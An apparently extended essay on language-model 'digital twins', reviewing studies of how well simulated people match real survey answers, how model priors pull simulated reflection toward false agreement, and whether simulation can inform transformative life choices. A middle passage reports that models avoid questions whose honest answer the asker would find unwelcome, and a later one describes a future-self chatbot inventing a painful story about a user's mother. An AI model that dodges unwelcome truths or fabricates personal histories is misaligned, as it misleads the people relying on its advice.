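Studies of digital twins often measure different things, so they disagree less than their headlines suggest. Suppose a thousand people rate from 0 to 100 how much they would enjoy working outdoors. The average is 50, and one of them, a monk, answers 80. He is cheerful and tends to answer about 5 points above the average on any question, so his 80 consists of the group average of 50, his general tendency of 5, and 25 points for how he feels about working outdoors in particular.

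A company planning a product may need only the 50, but an adviser to the monk needs the 25, which sets him apart on the question he is asking.

#### Group averages

Models are best at predicting which of two groups would give the higher answer to an opinion question, although they do it unevenly. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested this and found that Claude Opus 5 was right 82.9% of the time and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 was right 80.9% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics.

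Language models imitate people's answers more accurately on familiar questions. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that one system of digital twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight, which published the paper, surveys real people and so has something to gain from the result. Pew Research Center, which also polls real people, reports that studies have found that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate how much people disagree.

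Language models can match people's average response without predicting individuals' answers. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, re-examined 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, whose digital twins used GPT-4.1-mini. One experiment tested framing, the tendency to respond differently when the same facts are worded differently. The change of wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, a fair match. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003. In another experiment that correlation was 0.26, the highest of the 12, but the twins' average moved in the opposite direction from the humans'.

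#### Differences between people

A person's answers may differ from the average for lasting reasons or because they answered carelessly that day. Ahn and colleagues separated the two using questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, about four weeks apart. After subtracting the average answer to each question, they found that about 61% of the remaining variation was stable and 39% was noise.

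Of those 61 percentage points, 6 came from general tendencies, like the monk's extra 5 points, and 55 came from judgments particular to a question, like his extra 25. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only about a tenth of the particular judgments. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the particular judgments, so a better predictor could have recovered many more than the twins did.

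The twins mostly recovered judgments on questions that resembled the record. They recovered about a quarter of the stable particular judgments on ten questions about which policies people supported, but less than 1% on 29 questions about other things, where people's judgments were almost as stable. Ahn and colleagues cannot tell whether the records lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) built personas from people's earlier answers and tested them on later ones. The match was likewise closest in areas tied to stable attributes and values, such as family, politics and religion.

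Ahn and colleagues also compared twins with a simple baseline that predicts each person's answer as the average of other people's answers. The baseline was more accurate in all four datasets they examined, including Argyle's GPT-3 predictions. Accuracy below is out of 100, and can only be compared within each row because the datasets use different measures.

| Dataset | Model | Twins or simulated people | Average answer for everyone |
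|---|---|---|---|
| US election survey, 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| The later studies of the same panel | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Social science experiments | Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the twins, because a twin can respond to a question nobody has answered, while calculating an average requires other people's answers. But it shows that the twins' overall accuracy is no evidence that they captured anything specific to the individuals they imitate.

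Fine-tuning can make the problem harder to notice. In the later studies, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the panel's answers, which raised the spread of its predictions from 63% of the human spread to 93%. Yet the fine-tuned model recovered less than half as much of people's particular judgments as the ordinary version did. Its twins differed from one another about as much as real people do, but less often in the same ways as the people they imitated.

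### Tests on newer models

Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced, but in several tests newer models have not so far produced better twins. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and none beat GPT-4.1, whose best setting reached a correlation of 0.232. Wang and colleagues added a study of how American partisans see each other and tested six models on it, including GPT-5.4. They chose this study to favour the twins, since a person's party bears directly on the answers. They conclude that newer models improved some aspects of performance but didn't reliably reduce the number of humans a researcher would need to ask.

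The strongest result for digital twins comes from the revised paper by Park and colleagues, who reran their simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. Simulations given both a person's interview and their answers to other survey questions matched 72.8% of that person's answers on the General Social Survey. Simulations given only demographics matched 60.4%, barely more than the 59.3% from choosing the most common answer for everyone. People's own consistency was 79.5%, so the full simulations closed about two-thirds of the gap between that simple guess and people's own consistency, while the demographic simulations closed about a twentieth.

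Unlike the twins in *Funhouse Mirrors*, these twins agreed with their own human more often (73% of the time) than with a simulation of no particular person (64%). Twins built only from demographics agreed with their human 61% of the time and with the generic simulation 75% of the time. Using interviews and surveys also roughly halved seven of the eight statistical distortions that the researchers measured, but eliminated none. The simulations still exaggerated the effects of experiments by a median factor of 4.9, down from 8.2.

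The twins' accuracy may not be due mainly to the new model. With interviews alone, Opus 5.5 matched 69.4% of answers, compared with 68.9% for GPT-4o in 2024 on a slightly longer list of questions. Adding the survey answers raised accuracy by about three percentage points. The twins probably did well mainly because their records overlapped with the questions. The researchers removed questions that the interview had already asked in similar words, but they estimate that the interviews still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, the model can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Such inferences are useful, but they are drawn from the student's circumstances and reveal little about what the student cares about.

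Most of the useful information in the interviews was also fairly easy to collect. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a list of facts, which removed the person's way of speaking, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The simulations did worse on economic games, in which players decided how much real money to share with, or entrust to, someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting that everyone would make the average choice. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Richer records made the simulations somewhat worse at telling generous players from selfish ones. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves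 without showing how they act when money is at stake.

Three of the authors are founders of Simile, which sells simulations of this kind, and a fourth holds shares in it, though they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed. The result deserves replication by people with no stake in it, ideally with questions as unfamiliar as those in the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues. There, even a conventional statistical method given the full records and up to 650 other people's answers to the same question achieved a correlation below 0.29. A person's 500 earlier answers evidently lacked some of the information needed to predict how that person would differ from others on new questions.

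This suggests that a twin built from a long interview with the monk could predict many of his views on religion and family, but would do less well on questions about subjects he had never discussed, such as his question about the garden.

It also differs from every question in these studies, which compare twins with what people do say, not with what they would say after reflection. A change of mind after reflection can even raise a twin's score. If the monk thought hard about the garden for two weeks and then gave a different answer, the change would count as inconsistency. Normalized accuracy would then divide the twin's result by a smaller number, so a twin that had matched his first answer would score higher.

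## What the model supplies when the person's record runs out

A program that predicts what the monk would say today can draw on a record of what he has already said. But nothing in that record comes from a version of him who has spent a year in a garden and thought it over, so a prediction about that version has to rest largely on the simulator prior, which is what the model would predict before seeing any of the monk's data. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* describes two parts of such a prior, the general pattern of how people answer and the model's own default answer when it has no information about the person. The general pattern may well apply to the monk, but the default answer may reflect only how developers trained the model.

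### False convergence

Statisticians often combine a prior guess with noisy evidence by taking a weighted average. Language models don't explicitly do this calculation, but the invented numbers here illustrate how the prior can come to dominate the estimate as the imagined self becomes less like the actual one.

Suppose a scale measures how much someone wants to leave the monastery for the garden, with 0 in the middle. The program's prior, its estimate before it has anyone's data, is 0 with a variance of 1. A person's data then give a reading of their attitude, with a noise variance of 0.25. The right weight for the reading is the prior variance divided by the sum of the two variances, 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the prior gets the other 0.2. If one monk's record gives a reading of +2 and another's gives −2, the program predicts +1.6 and −1.6.

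The same records are a much poorer guide to what the monks would want after years of learning and reflection. Suppose idealization adds 3.75 to the noise variance, bringing it to 4. The weight on each monk's data falls to 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and the program predicts +0.4 and −0.4.

The gap between the predictions for the two monks shrank from 3.2 points to 0.8 because the program has less evidence about what either man would want, so it moved both predictions towards its prior. The smaller gap is not evidence that the monks would converge when they reflect. Their informed selves might agree, or they might be further apart than before.

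Moving towards the prior keeps the expected error small, but it is a mistake to read the resulting cautious guess as a moderate opinion. A program that reported its uncertainty would make this mistake less likely. In the example, the standard deviation of its estimate rises from about 0.45 to about 0.9, so its prediction for the keener monk is +0.4, give or take 0.9, which covers both leaving and staying. A digital twin that answers in the monk's own voice usually leaves out this uncertainty.

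### Signs of the prior in real simulations

If actual twins work roughly like this, their answers should be too high for people who score low and too low for people who score high. A twin's error (its answer minus the person's) should therefore fall as the person's answer rises. In the worked example, it falls by 0.2 for each extra point when the person's data have a weight of 0.8, and by 0.8 when they have a weight of 0.2. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found that the error fell as the person's answer rose across their tasks. It fell less steeply when they gave the models more data about a person, or data more relevant to the personality questions they were asking.

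Some fall would appear even with a perfect predictor, because some extreme answers are careless. The fall shrinks as the data improve, which is better evidence that the model is using a prior.

A longer record doesn't necessarily help. In the personality test from *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, predictions for people with very high or very low scores often stayed near the middle, and giving the models more of a person's social media posts did not consistently reduce the errors. When the researchers gave the models a person's personality scores directly, GPT-4 could produce fairly consistent answers, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. So GPT-4 could imitate an unusual personality described in the prompt, but the models often failed to infer one from a person's writing.

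The model's prior may depend on the person's description. For someone described as a monk, it may be the model's picture of a typical monk rather than a single midpoint used for everyone. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) measured how well the attributes in a person's description predict the answers. They accounted for about 19% of the variance in people's own answers, but about 70% of the variance in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. On some questions, the simulated answers still varied more than the human ones. On reflection, two monks' twins may therefore move closer together while a monk's twin and an atheist's move apart, with no evidence that the people themselves would change in either way.

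Simulated people also tend to have more consistent opinions than real ones. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) gave the same questionnaire to more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science and to simulated versions of both groups. The simulations reproduced differences between the two professions, but their views were more coherent than the humans'. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports a similar finding by Shi and Haupt, whose simulated philosophers' answers were too strongly correlated across questions.

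People expect reflection to make beliefs more coherent. Carlsmith's Giovanni, for example, has to give up one of his conflicting beliefs about suits and drowning children. A simulated Giovanni may have no conflicting beliefs to begin with. If he gives a coherent answer after the program simulates reflection, the coherence may have come from the model's prior rather than from reasoning about Giovanni's beliefs.

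### Approved answers and similar models

Zhang and Ma's twins also leaned towards answers that experts would approve of. One task used a vaccine decision to test omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than harm caused by doing nothing. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, whereas the twins refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time, depending on the model. In a betting task, all the models chose the strategy that wins most often, but only 30% of people did.

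The twins were meant to answer as particular people, many of whom would have refused the vaccine. The twins' answers may instead be the ones that better-informed people would give. If the model's prior is strong enough to override a person's mistakes, it might also override their ideals, and someone reading only the output could not tell which had happened.

The training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant may also affect what it tells a person about their good. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose one question from each pair and answer it. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably find unwelcome. The difference in ratings implies that such a question would lose to an otherwise similar one about 86% of the time. The models also avoided questions that asked for ethical judgments.

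An ideal adviser would often have to tell people things they don't want to hear, so reluctance to do that would be a serious fault. But the study measured which questions models chose, not whether they softened their advice after choosing. It also argues that many of the preferences it found are hard to explain by what developers rewarded in training. So we can't assume that developers intended every value a model brings to a simulation, or even that anyone knows where it came from.

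All 20 models had fairly similar preferences between types of question, with a typical correlation of about 0.79 between two models' rankings. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) also found similarity when they compared the meaning of models' answers to open-ended questions. Answers from different models had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82, and they warned that combining several models might not produce real diversity.

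Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores mean little without a fair comparison, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and some vocabulary. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still had a similarity above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained, but nobody had collected human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that suitable prompts made the answers more diverse.

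*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) collected human answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The average similarity was 0.535 among answers from language models and 0.347 among answers people wrote themselves. People asked for data deletion nearly three times as often as the models did. This is only one question, but the results suggest that models' answers really are more alike than people's and can leave out something people care about.

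### Simulated people who learn and discuss

False convergence is easiest to see when researchers make simulated people reflect together. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) created 640 simulated South Koreans and asked them to choose between two positions on each of eight policy questions. Groups of six then debated for three rounds. Some groups began with everyone holding one position, some with everyone holding the other, and some evenly split. On six of the seven questions for which the researchers could test this, all three kinds of group ended up close together. Sometimes most of a group ended up holding a position that nobody in it had held at the start.

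Most of the movement toward agreement didn't depend on anything the simulated people said to each other, even though the result looks like what a defender of ideal observers might hope for. When Jang and colleagues stopped the simulated people from seeing each other's contributions, the groups finished in nearly the same place as before. Adding one line to remind each simulated person of their starting position sharply reduced the movement.

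Jang and colleagues could also compare their simulation with a real panel of South Korean citizens, which considered in 2017 whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming construction at the start, 59.3% after studying the issue, and 59.2% after a three-day discussion. The researchers built 498 simulated people from real survey records and ran the process with six models. The share in favour of resuming at the start ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After the simulated people had read summaries of the arguments and debated them, it ranged from 31% to 49%.

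The models had become much more alike, and all six had reached the opposite conclusion from the real panel, even though they gave the panel's recommendation correctly when the researchers asked them directly. The simulation lacked the real event's experts and moderators, and it described each person only by age, sex, province, occupation and party. That limits what the study can prove about twins with richer records, but a model's prior should also have the most influence when the record is this sparse.

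*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) is the study that comes closest to asking a model for someone's better-informed views. It used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters read balanced briefings on policy and discussed them. For each participant they simulated, the researchers gave five models 13 facts, such as age, party and income, then asked the same questions with and without a briefing. Five questions concerned the opposing party's supporters, including whether they think clearly. The table gives the change in hostility towards them on a scale from 0 to 10.

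| Who answered | Change after the briefing |
|---|---|
| The real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

The profiles and briefings were of the same kind for every model, so most of the difference between a rise of 0.50 and a fall of 1.42 must come from the models. Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, the two models they tested this way. More than half of the briefing's apparent effect on Gemini could therefore have come from reading any text. Compared with the irrelevant articles, the real briefing made GPT-5.1 more hostile by 1.25 points and Gemini less hostile by about 0.6.

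The participants had moderated discussions as well as the briefing, so their −0.21 doesn't measure the effect of reading alone. Developers have also since replaced these models. But the models' response to the irrelevant articles is a fault regardless of the human figure, because reading about pasta shouldn't improve anyone's opinion of their political opponents.

### What the prior may know about people

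A defender of simulation can reply that a prior is useful when it is accurate. A surgeon meeting a patient for the first time still knows how most people recover from the operation. The monk has never worked as a gardener, but many people have changed their way of life and written about it, and a model trained on their writing may have learned real patterns in how people change.

Models seem to have real knowledge about people in general. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), researchers recorded their predictions before surveying anyone. The simulations' ranking of 22 new questions by average answer correlated at 0.71 with the real ranking. For three of four ways of dividing people into groups, the simulations also predicted which questions the groups would answer differently. *Beyond Averages* (2026) tested models on data from an unpublished 2010 experiment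 on Korean instant noodles, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. The models reproduced people's preferences under different promotions reasonably well, but not how much individual purchases varied.

The model's general knowledge can also help it interpret one person's record. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which covers the same 19 studies as *Funhouse Mirrors*, compared the twins with a conventional statistical method. That method needed about 180 people's answers to each new question before its predictions correlated with people's answers as well as the twins' did. The twins needed no such answers, so the model must have supplied some knowledge of how traits go together.

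The prior can even be the best available guess. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that when nearly everyone gives the same answer, personal details only add noise and may move the model away from a correct default. This fits the bleach case, where it would be better for a program to ignore almost everything about the drinker.

The monk's case requires a model to predict how people change, and the evidence that models can do this is weaker. In survey experiments, researchers vary what people read or how a question is worded, and *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that earlier simulations predicted the effects about as well as human forecasters did. But models mostly got the size or direction of the change wrong for the nuclear panel and America in One Room, where people spent much longer learning and discussing. A model's prior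 may therefore be a fair guide to how most people react to a paragraph but still predict poorly what they would think after a year of reflection.

### Separating the person from the model

A designer can estimate how much the prior contributes by giving one person's data to several models. Suppose two models follow the worked example, except that one has a prior of +1.25, in favour of the garden, and the other has a prior of −1.25.

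| Prediction | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Keener monk today | +1.85 | +1.35 |
| More reluctant monk today | −1.35 | −1.85 |
| Keener monk, informed | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| More reluctant monk, informed | +0.6 | −1.4 |

For the monks as they are today, switching models changes the prediction by 0.5, and switching monks changes it by 3.2. For their informed selves, switching models changes it by 2, and switching monks changes it by only 0.8. The first model predicts that both monks would leave on reflection, and the second predicts that both would stay. Someone who used only one model would see the two monks agree and have no sign that the answer depended on which model they used.

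Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, simulated a social network and rotated the same personas among different models. With four models in the network, the choice of model explained 31.7% of the variation in how many comments a simulated user's posts received, and the persona explained 5.6%. Comment counts measure popularity rather than opinion. But when models with assigned personas rated themselves in *Stable Personas* (2026), the persona explained 92.3% of the variation in their ratings and the model explained 0.3%.

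The two results are compatible if a persona affects a model's output more when it bears more directly on what the researchers measure. An explicit instruction about a trait leaves a model little to fill in when it rates itself on that trait, but a user's biography and old posts provide much less information about how many comments the next post will attract. The monk's record is probably more like the biography when a model has to predict what he would want after years outside.

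Comparing models can't detect a prior they all share. If both models in the table had a prior of +1.25, they would agree about both monks because of that prior. To detect a shared prior, a designer can keep the model fixed and replace the monk's record with another monk's, remove it, or reverse what he said about solitude. If this changes the prediction of his present view but barely changes the prediction of his informed view, the model is supplying most of the informed view.

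A large change doesn't prove that the model has used the data well, though. Jang and colleagues asked simulated South Koreans whether climate policy should give priority to renewable energy or to recycling technology. Among real people, 51% chose renewables. Among the simulated people, 76% did when the prompt contained only demographic facts. Adding a full life story lowered that to 12%, which was further from the real figure.

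A simulated person's answers should not change when only the wording or format of the prompt does. *Probable but Not Valid* reports that models' survey answers depend strongly on the order and labelling of the options. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) offers a thorough way to measure such effects, by testing 3,125 combinations of prompt wording for each model and question. One variation rewords a description of a 28-year-old who puts off her financial paperwork, while keeping roughly the same facts. If a rewording like this changes what the monk's informed self recommends, part of the recommendation came from neither the monk nor any knowledge of how people change.

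These comparisons can't separate knowledge about people from values that a model acquired in training, because both would favour the garden whichever monk the program was simulating. To separate them, a designer needs cases in which real people learned something and moved away from the answer that the model favours. The nuclear panel is one such case. Its support for the reactors rose slightly after its members studied the issue, while support fell in five of the six models after they received the summaries. That fall didn't come from knowledge of how this panel would respond.

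A designer with access to a model's earlier versions could also compare it before and after the training that made it an assistant. If the preference for the garden appeared only afterwards, the assistant training would be the likely source. Finding the preference in both versions wouldn't prove that it was knowledge, because the writing the model first learned from is also skewed. For example, people who leave a monastery and write about it may be more likely to appear in that writing than people who stay and keep silent.

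## Whether simulation can supply the missing experience

Even if a model learned from a perfectly balanced collection of memoirs by monks who left and monks who stayed, the monk who consulted it might still not know what living as a gardener would be like for him. L. A. Paul argued in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* that people face this ignorance in many of their biggest choices, and that they can end it only by having the experience.

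### Learning something new and becoming someone new

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, applies the argument to having a first child. Couples usually try to picture life with a child and compare it with life without one. In decision theory's formal version of this comparison, they give each possible outcome a value and a probability, then choose the option with the highest expected value. Rough figures are good enough, but Paul thinks couples can't supply even a rough value for what being a parent would be like.

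Paul borrows the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour. When Mary leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that until then Mary can't know whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly, so she has no basis for giving the experience a value. More cautious rules of choice don't help, because someone who picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad still has to know how bad each outcome is. Mary might guess correctly that red will frighten her, but Paul says the guess would be lucky rather than rational.

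Paul calls an experience like Mary's epistemically transformative. A personally transformative experience changes people's core preferences, and an experience can be one without being the other. Tasting Vegemite for the first time teaches people something they couldn't have known before but rarely changes what they care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will make him lose his ideals. He comes from an aristocratic family, so the inheritance may change what he cares about without teaching him much about what a rich man's life is like.

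Several philosophers deny that parenthood is as unknowable in advance as seeing red is for Mary. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has brought up a much younger sibling has some evidence of what it is like. Paul replies that having a child may not be transformative for such a person, because the transformation happened earlier. Amy Kind thinks that a person with a good enough imagination could start from the experience of babysitting and gradually come to imagine parenthood.

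Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa instead accept that we may not know what an experience is like, but deny that this matters. They imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they can't describe. It is rational to look, even without knowing what the experience is like. Paul answers that people who reason this way are no longer choosing by what the experience would be like for them. This is a fair defence of her argument, which is about choosing in that way. But an ideal adviser only needs to judge correctly how good a life would be for someone, and the mystery box suggests that it could sometimes do so without having the experience itself.

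A simulator therefore can't do much about the monk's own ignorance. Paul thinks that even if a perfect duplicate of someone had a child and reported back, the report probably wouldn't be enough for that person to know what having a child was like. A program that speaks in the monk's voice is in no better position than the duplicate. It might still estimate how much he would value the garden and predict how the garden would change his values, but that prediction wouldn't settle whether to judge the change by his old values or his new ones.

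### Asking people who have lived the option

A program could collect reports from hundreds of former monks who became gardeners, and from others who stayed, and pick out the reports of those most like this monk. Nobody would have to live two lives, so it wouldn't matter that one life can spoil a person for another. Neither the program nor the monk needs the experience, as long as the reports carry enough information about its value.

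In *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (2026), Daniel Villiger, a philosopher at the universities of Zurich and Oxford, argues that AI can't make transformative choices rational, because the data it would need to predict a person's values do not exist. He argues this even while granting that an AI system draws the correct conclusion from whatever relevant data it has.

Part of Villiger's argument is that comparing different people's scores requires a way to convert between their scales, just as comparing the scores of one person's informed selves did. Two fixed points shared by both scales would make this possible, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but Villiger finds no such points linking one person's values to another's. Ratings from 1 for "extremely unliked" to 7 for "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but people may understand the words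 differently, the steps between ratings may not be equal, and liking is only part of what makes an outcome valuable.

He also argues that a personalized prediction can't use the person's own values for the new experience. A program might know how often someone watches videos of babies, but it needs a generalization to predict from this how they would value parenthood. If the generalization comes from other people, the predicted value belongs to a group that resembles this person. A generalization from the person's own past, such as a pattern of writing warmly about things they later enjoyed, isn't about parenthood, which they have never experienced.

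This second argument seems to rest on a confusion between where evidence comes from and what it is about. A doctor uses other patients' results to predict how a drug will affect a new patient, and the prediction is still about the new patient. Villiger considers the reply that only accuracy matters, but he answers it by discussing changes in the person's values, which is a different problem.

His claim that the data don't exist is also too strong. Parents rate their lives in surveys, and former monks could do the same. The John Templeton Foundation reports that Paul and a colleague are surveying expectant parents before and after the birth, to see whether they feel they have learned something profound that only the experience could teach. A similar survey could record how people's values and satisfaction change. Villiger himself accepts that a streaming service can make it more likely that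 someone will enjoy a film they haven't seen. The viewer has watched hundreds of other films, so the service can keep checking its predictions about them. The monk has made no earlier choices of this size, so there is weaker evidence about him, but there is still some.

The strength of this evidence depends partly on how closely the people being compared match. The philosopher Sarah Moss imagines that half of the people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who might decline an epidural can't assume they have a 50% chance of finding birth miraculous. Similarly, the monk entered the monastery as a small child, so he might respond to the outside world quite differently from men who joined at thirty. A program can't correct for such differences if nobody recorded them.

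The problem of scales remains, but some choices don't need an exact scale. Rachel McKinnon discusses people considering a gender transition who are severely depressed and at risk of suicide. They may not know what life after transition would be like, but their present life is bad enough to make the choice rational. A monk in despair could reason similarly, but a contented monk couldn't. He would hear from gardeners and monks who each like their own life, and few of them could compare the two. The program would have to compare them, on a scale its designer had chosen.

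### Giving each copy one life

Sobel's adviser needed amnesia because a single mind had to live every life. A program could start many copies of the simulated monk from the same point and give each only one life, so a copy could have a first kiss without having to forget earlier ones. The matching problem is also smaller, since an accurate copy would resemble the current monk more closely than any former monk could.

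The copies also provide the anchors that Villiger couldn't find, because they share all the monk's memories from before they diverged. Suppose that after forty simulated years, two copies each rate two boyhood memories they share and their own life as a whole.

| | A boyhood illness | First day singing in the choir | His own life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy who stayed | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Copy who left | 1 | 5 | 6 |

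At face value, the monastery wins by 7 to 6. But the gardener may now use the numbers more sparingly. If the illness and the choir mean the same to both men, each of his points above 1 is worth two of the other man's. His life then scores 1 + (5 × 2) = 11, and the garden wins by 11 to 7. He may instead use the numbers as he always did and care less about singing in church, in which case 7 to 6 is the right comparison. We can't tell from the ratings which has happened, because a life that changes someone's values can also change how much the anchors matter to them.

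Someone also has to compare the copies' reports. Each copy is poorly placed to do this because it has led only one life, like the members of Muehlhauser and crazy88's parliament. A fresh copy has lived neither life, and the real monk has only the reports, which on Paul's view wouldn't tell him what gardening is like. The program could merge all the memories into one mind, but that mind would face the problem with recall that Sobel raised against the amnesia model.

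Villiger raises a further difficulty about a "digital twin plus parenthood", a copy of a person changed in the way that having a child would change them. How parenthood changes someone depends on the child, and nobody knows in advance which child that will be. The monk's life outside would also depend on whom he met. The program would therefore have to run many versions of each life and report how they varied. Villiger also doubts that talking to such a twin would make people feel closer to their future selves than talking to a real parent who used to be much like them, since the twin only simulates having become a parent.

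### Predicting satisfaction directly

The program could predict a single number for each option, how satisfied the monk would be in ten years, without simulating either life. Nobody would need to know what either life is like, so this avoids the requirement that an adviser appreciate every life before judging it. A crude statistical model might predict satisfaction reasonably well.

But a forecast of later satisfaction uses the values the person will have later. Suppose the monk, by his present values, rates life in the monastery 7 out of 10 and life in the garden 3. If he leaves, there is a 70% chance he will come to rate the garden 9, and a 30% chance he will keep his present values and rate it 3. His expected rating after leaving is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2. If he stays, his values and his rating of 7 won't change. The program therefore recommends the garden.

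That recommendation gives his present values no weight. If they count equally with his later ones, leaving scores 5.1, the average of 3 and 7.2, while the score for staying remains 7. Leaving scores higher only if his later values get more than about 95% of the weight. A program that reports only "7.2 against 7" omits the assumption that his later values get all the weight.

Richard Pettigrew's answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to combine the values of a person's past, present and possible future selves, weighting the possible ones by how likely they are. He proposes a way of matching intervals on the different selves' scales so that the numbers can be added. Paul objects that this treats a person's future selves like other people and assumes the scales can be compared. The strongest part of Villiger's case is his point that the weights are a normative matter,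 which prediction could not settle even with perfect data.

Villiger also discusses a warning from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin that a recommender system can become more accurate by changing what people like. If the system keeps suggesting the same type of film, viewers may grow to like that type. Similarly, a program that talked to the monk about gardens every evening could make its own forecast come true.

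### Conversations with simulated future selves

Some researchers have built simulated future selves for people to talk to. In *Future You*, Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues (2024) asked young adults about their pasts and their hopes for the age of 60. GPT-3.5 turned the answers into a life story, then chatted with each participant as their 60-year-old self, alongside an artificially aged photograph of them. The model's instructions described each person as successful in their chosen career.

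The final sample of 344 people, aged 18 to 30, was divided into four groups. One group talked to their future selves, another talked to an ordinary chatbot, a third only answered the questions about their lives, and a fourth only filled in surveys before and after. On a seven-point scale, anxiety fell by 0.68 in the future-self group and rose by 0.21 in the survey-only group. It fell by 0.12 in the chatbot group, and the difference between the chatbot and future-self groups narrowly missed statistical significance. In the future-self group, people's sense of connection to their future selves rose by 0.42, more than in any other group. The conversation had no significant effect on optimism, insight, self-reflection or concern for future consequences.

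None of these measures shows whether the simulated 60-year-old resembled the person the participant will become. A reporter tried the system for Popular Science's *I spoke to a 60-year-old AI version of myself*. When he asked his older self about regrets, the program made up a story in which he had neglected his mother to finish his first book and she had died before it came out. The article quotes Pat Pataranutaporn describing the simulation as a possibility and not a prophecy.

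Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, came closer to the idea of giving each copy a different life. They asked 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 to name a decision they were facing and two options, A and B. Most participants then talked for seven to ten minutes to one or more simulated versions of themselves, 30 years older, each of which had taken a different option. The versions had the participant's aged face and cloned voice, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated what they said. For one group, the program also generated a third option, such as a career as a professor of bioengineering for someone torn between medicine and engineering. A control group of 37 thought the decision over on their own.

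| Future selves in the conversation | Change of choice | This group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one who chose A | To A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| The one who chose B | To B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Both | To either A or B | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| Both, and one who chose a third option | To the third option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

UCLA Anderson Review's *As AI Advances, Tools to Connect to Your Future Self* reports that meeting one future self roughly doubled the shift towards that self's path, but the evidence is thin. The paper gives p-values of 0.068 and 0.054 for the two single-self groups, both just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The first result seems even weaker, because it compares 7 people out of 38 with 3 out of 37, and the same kind of test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.17, even in its more lenient one-sided form. The results for two and three selves are stronger. But the control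 group never heard a third option, so the 20% may show only that people will consider a good option once someone suggests it.

The researchers wrote every future to turn out well, so the balanced group compared two success stories, a poor test of which life would suit them. Participants rated how accurate their future selves seemed, but nobody measured whether those selves were accurate. The study also recorded what people intended to do, not what they did. Participants' sense of connection to their future selves rose in every group, including the one that only thought about the decision, with no significant difference between groups.

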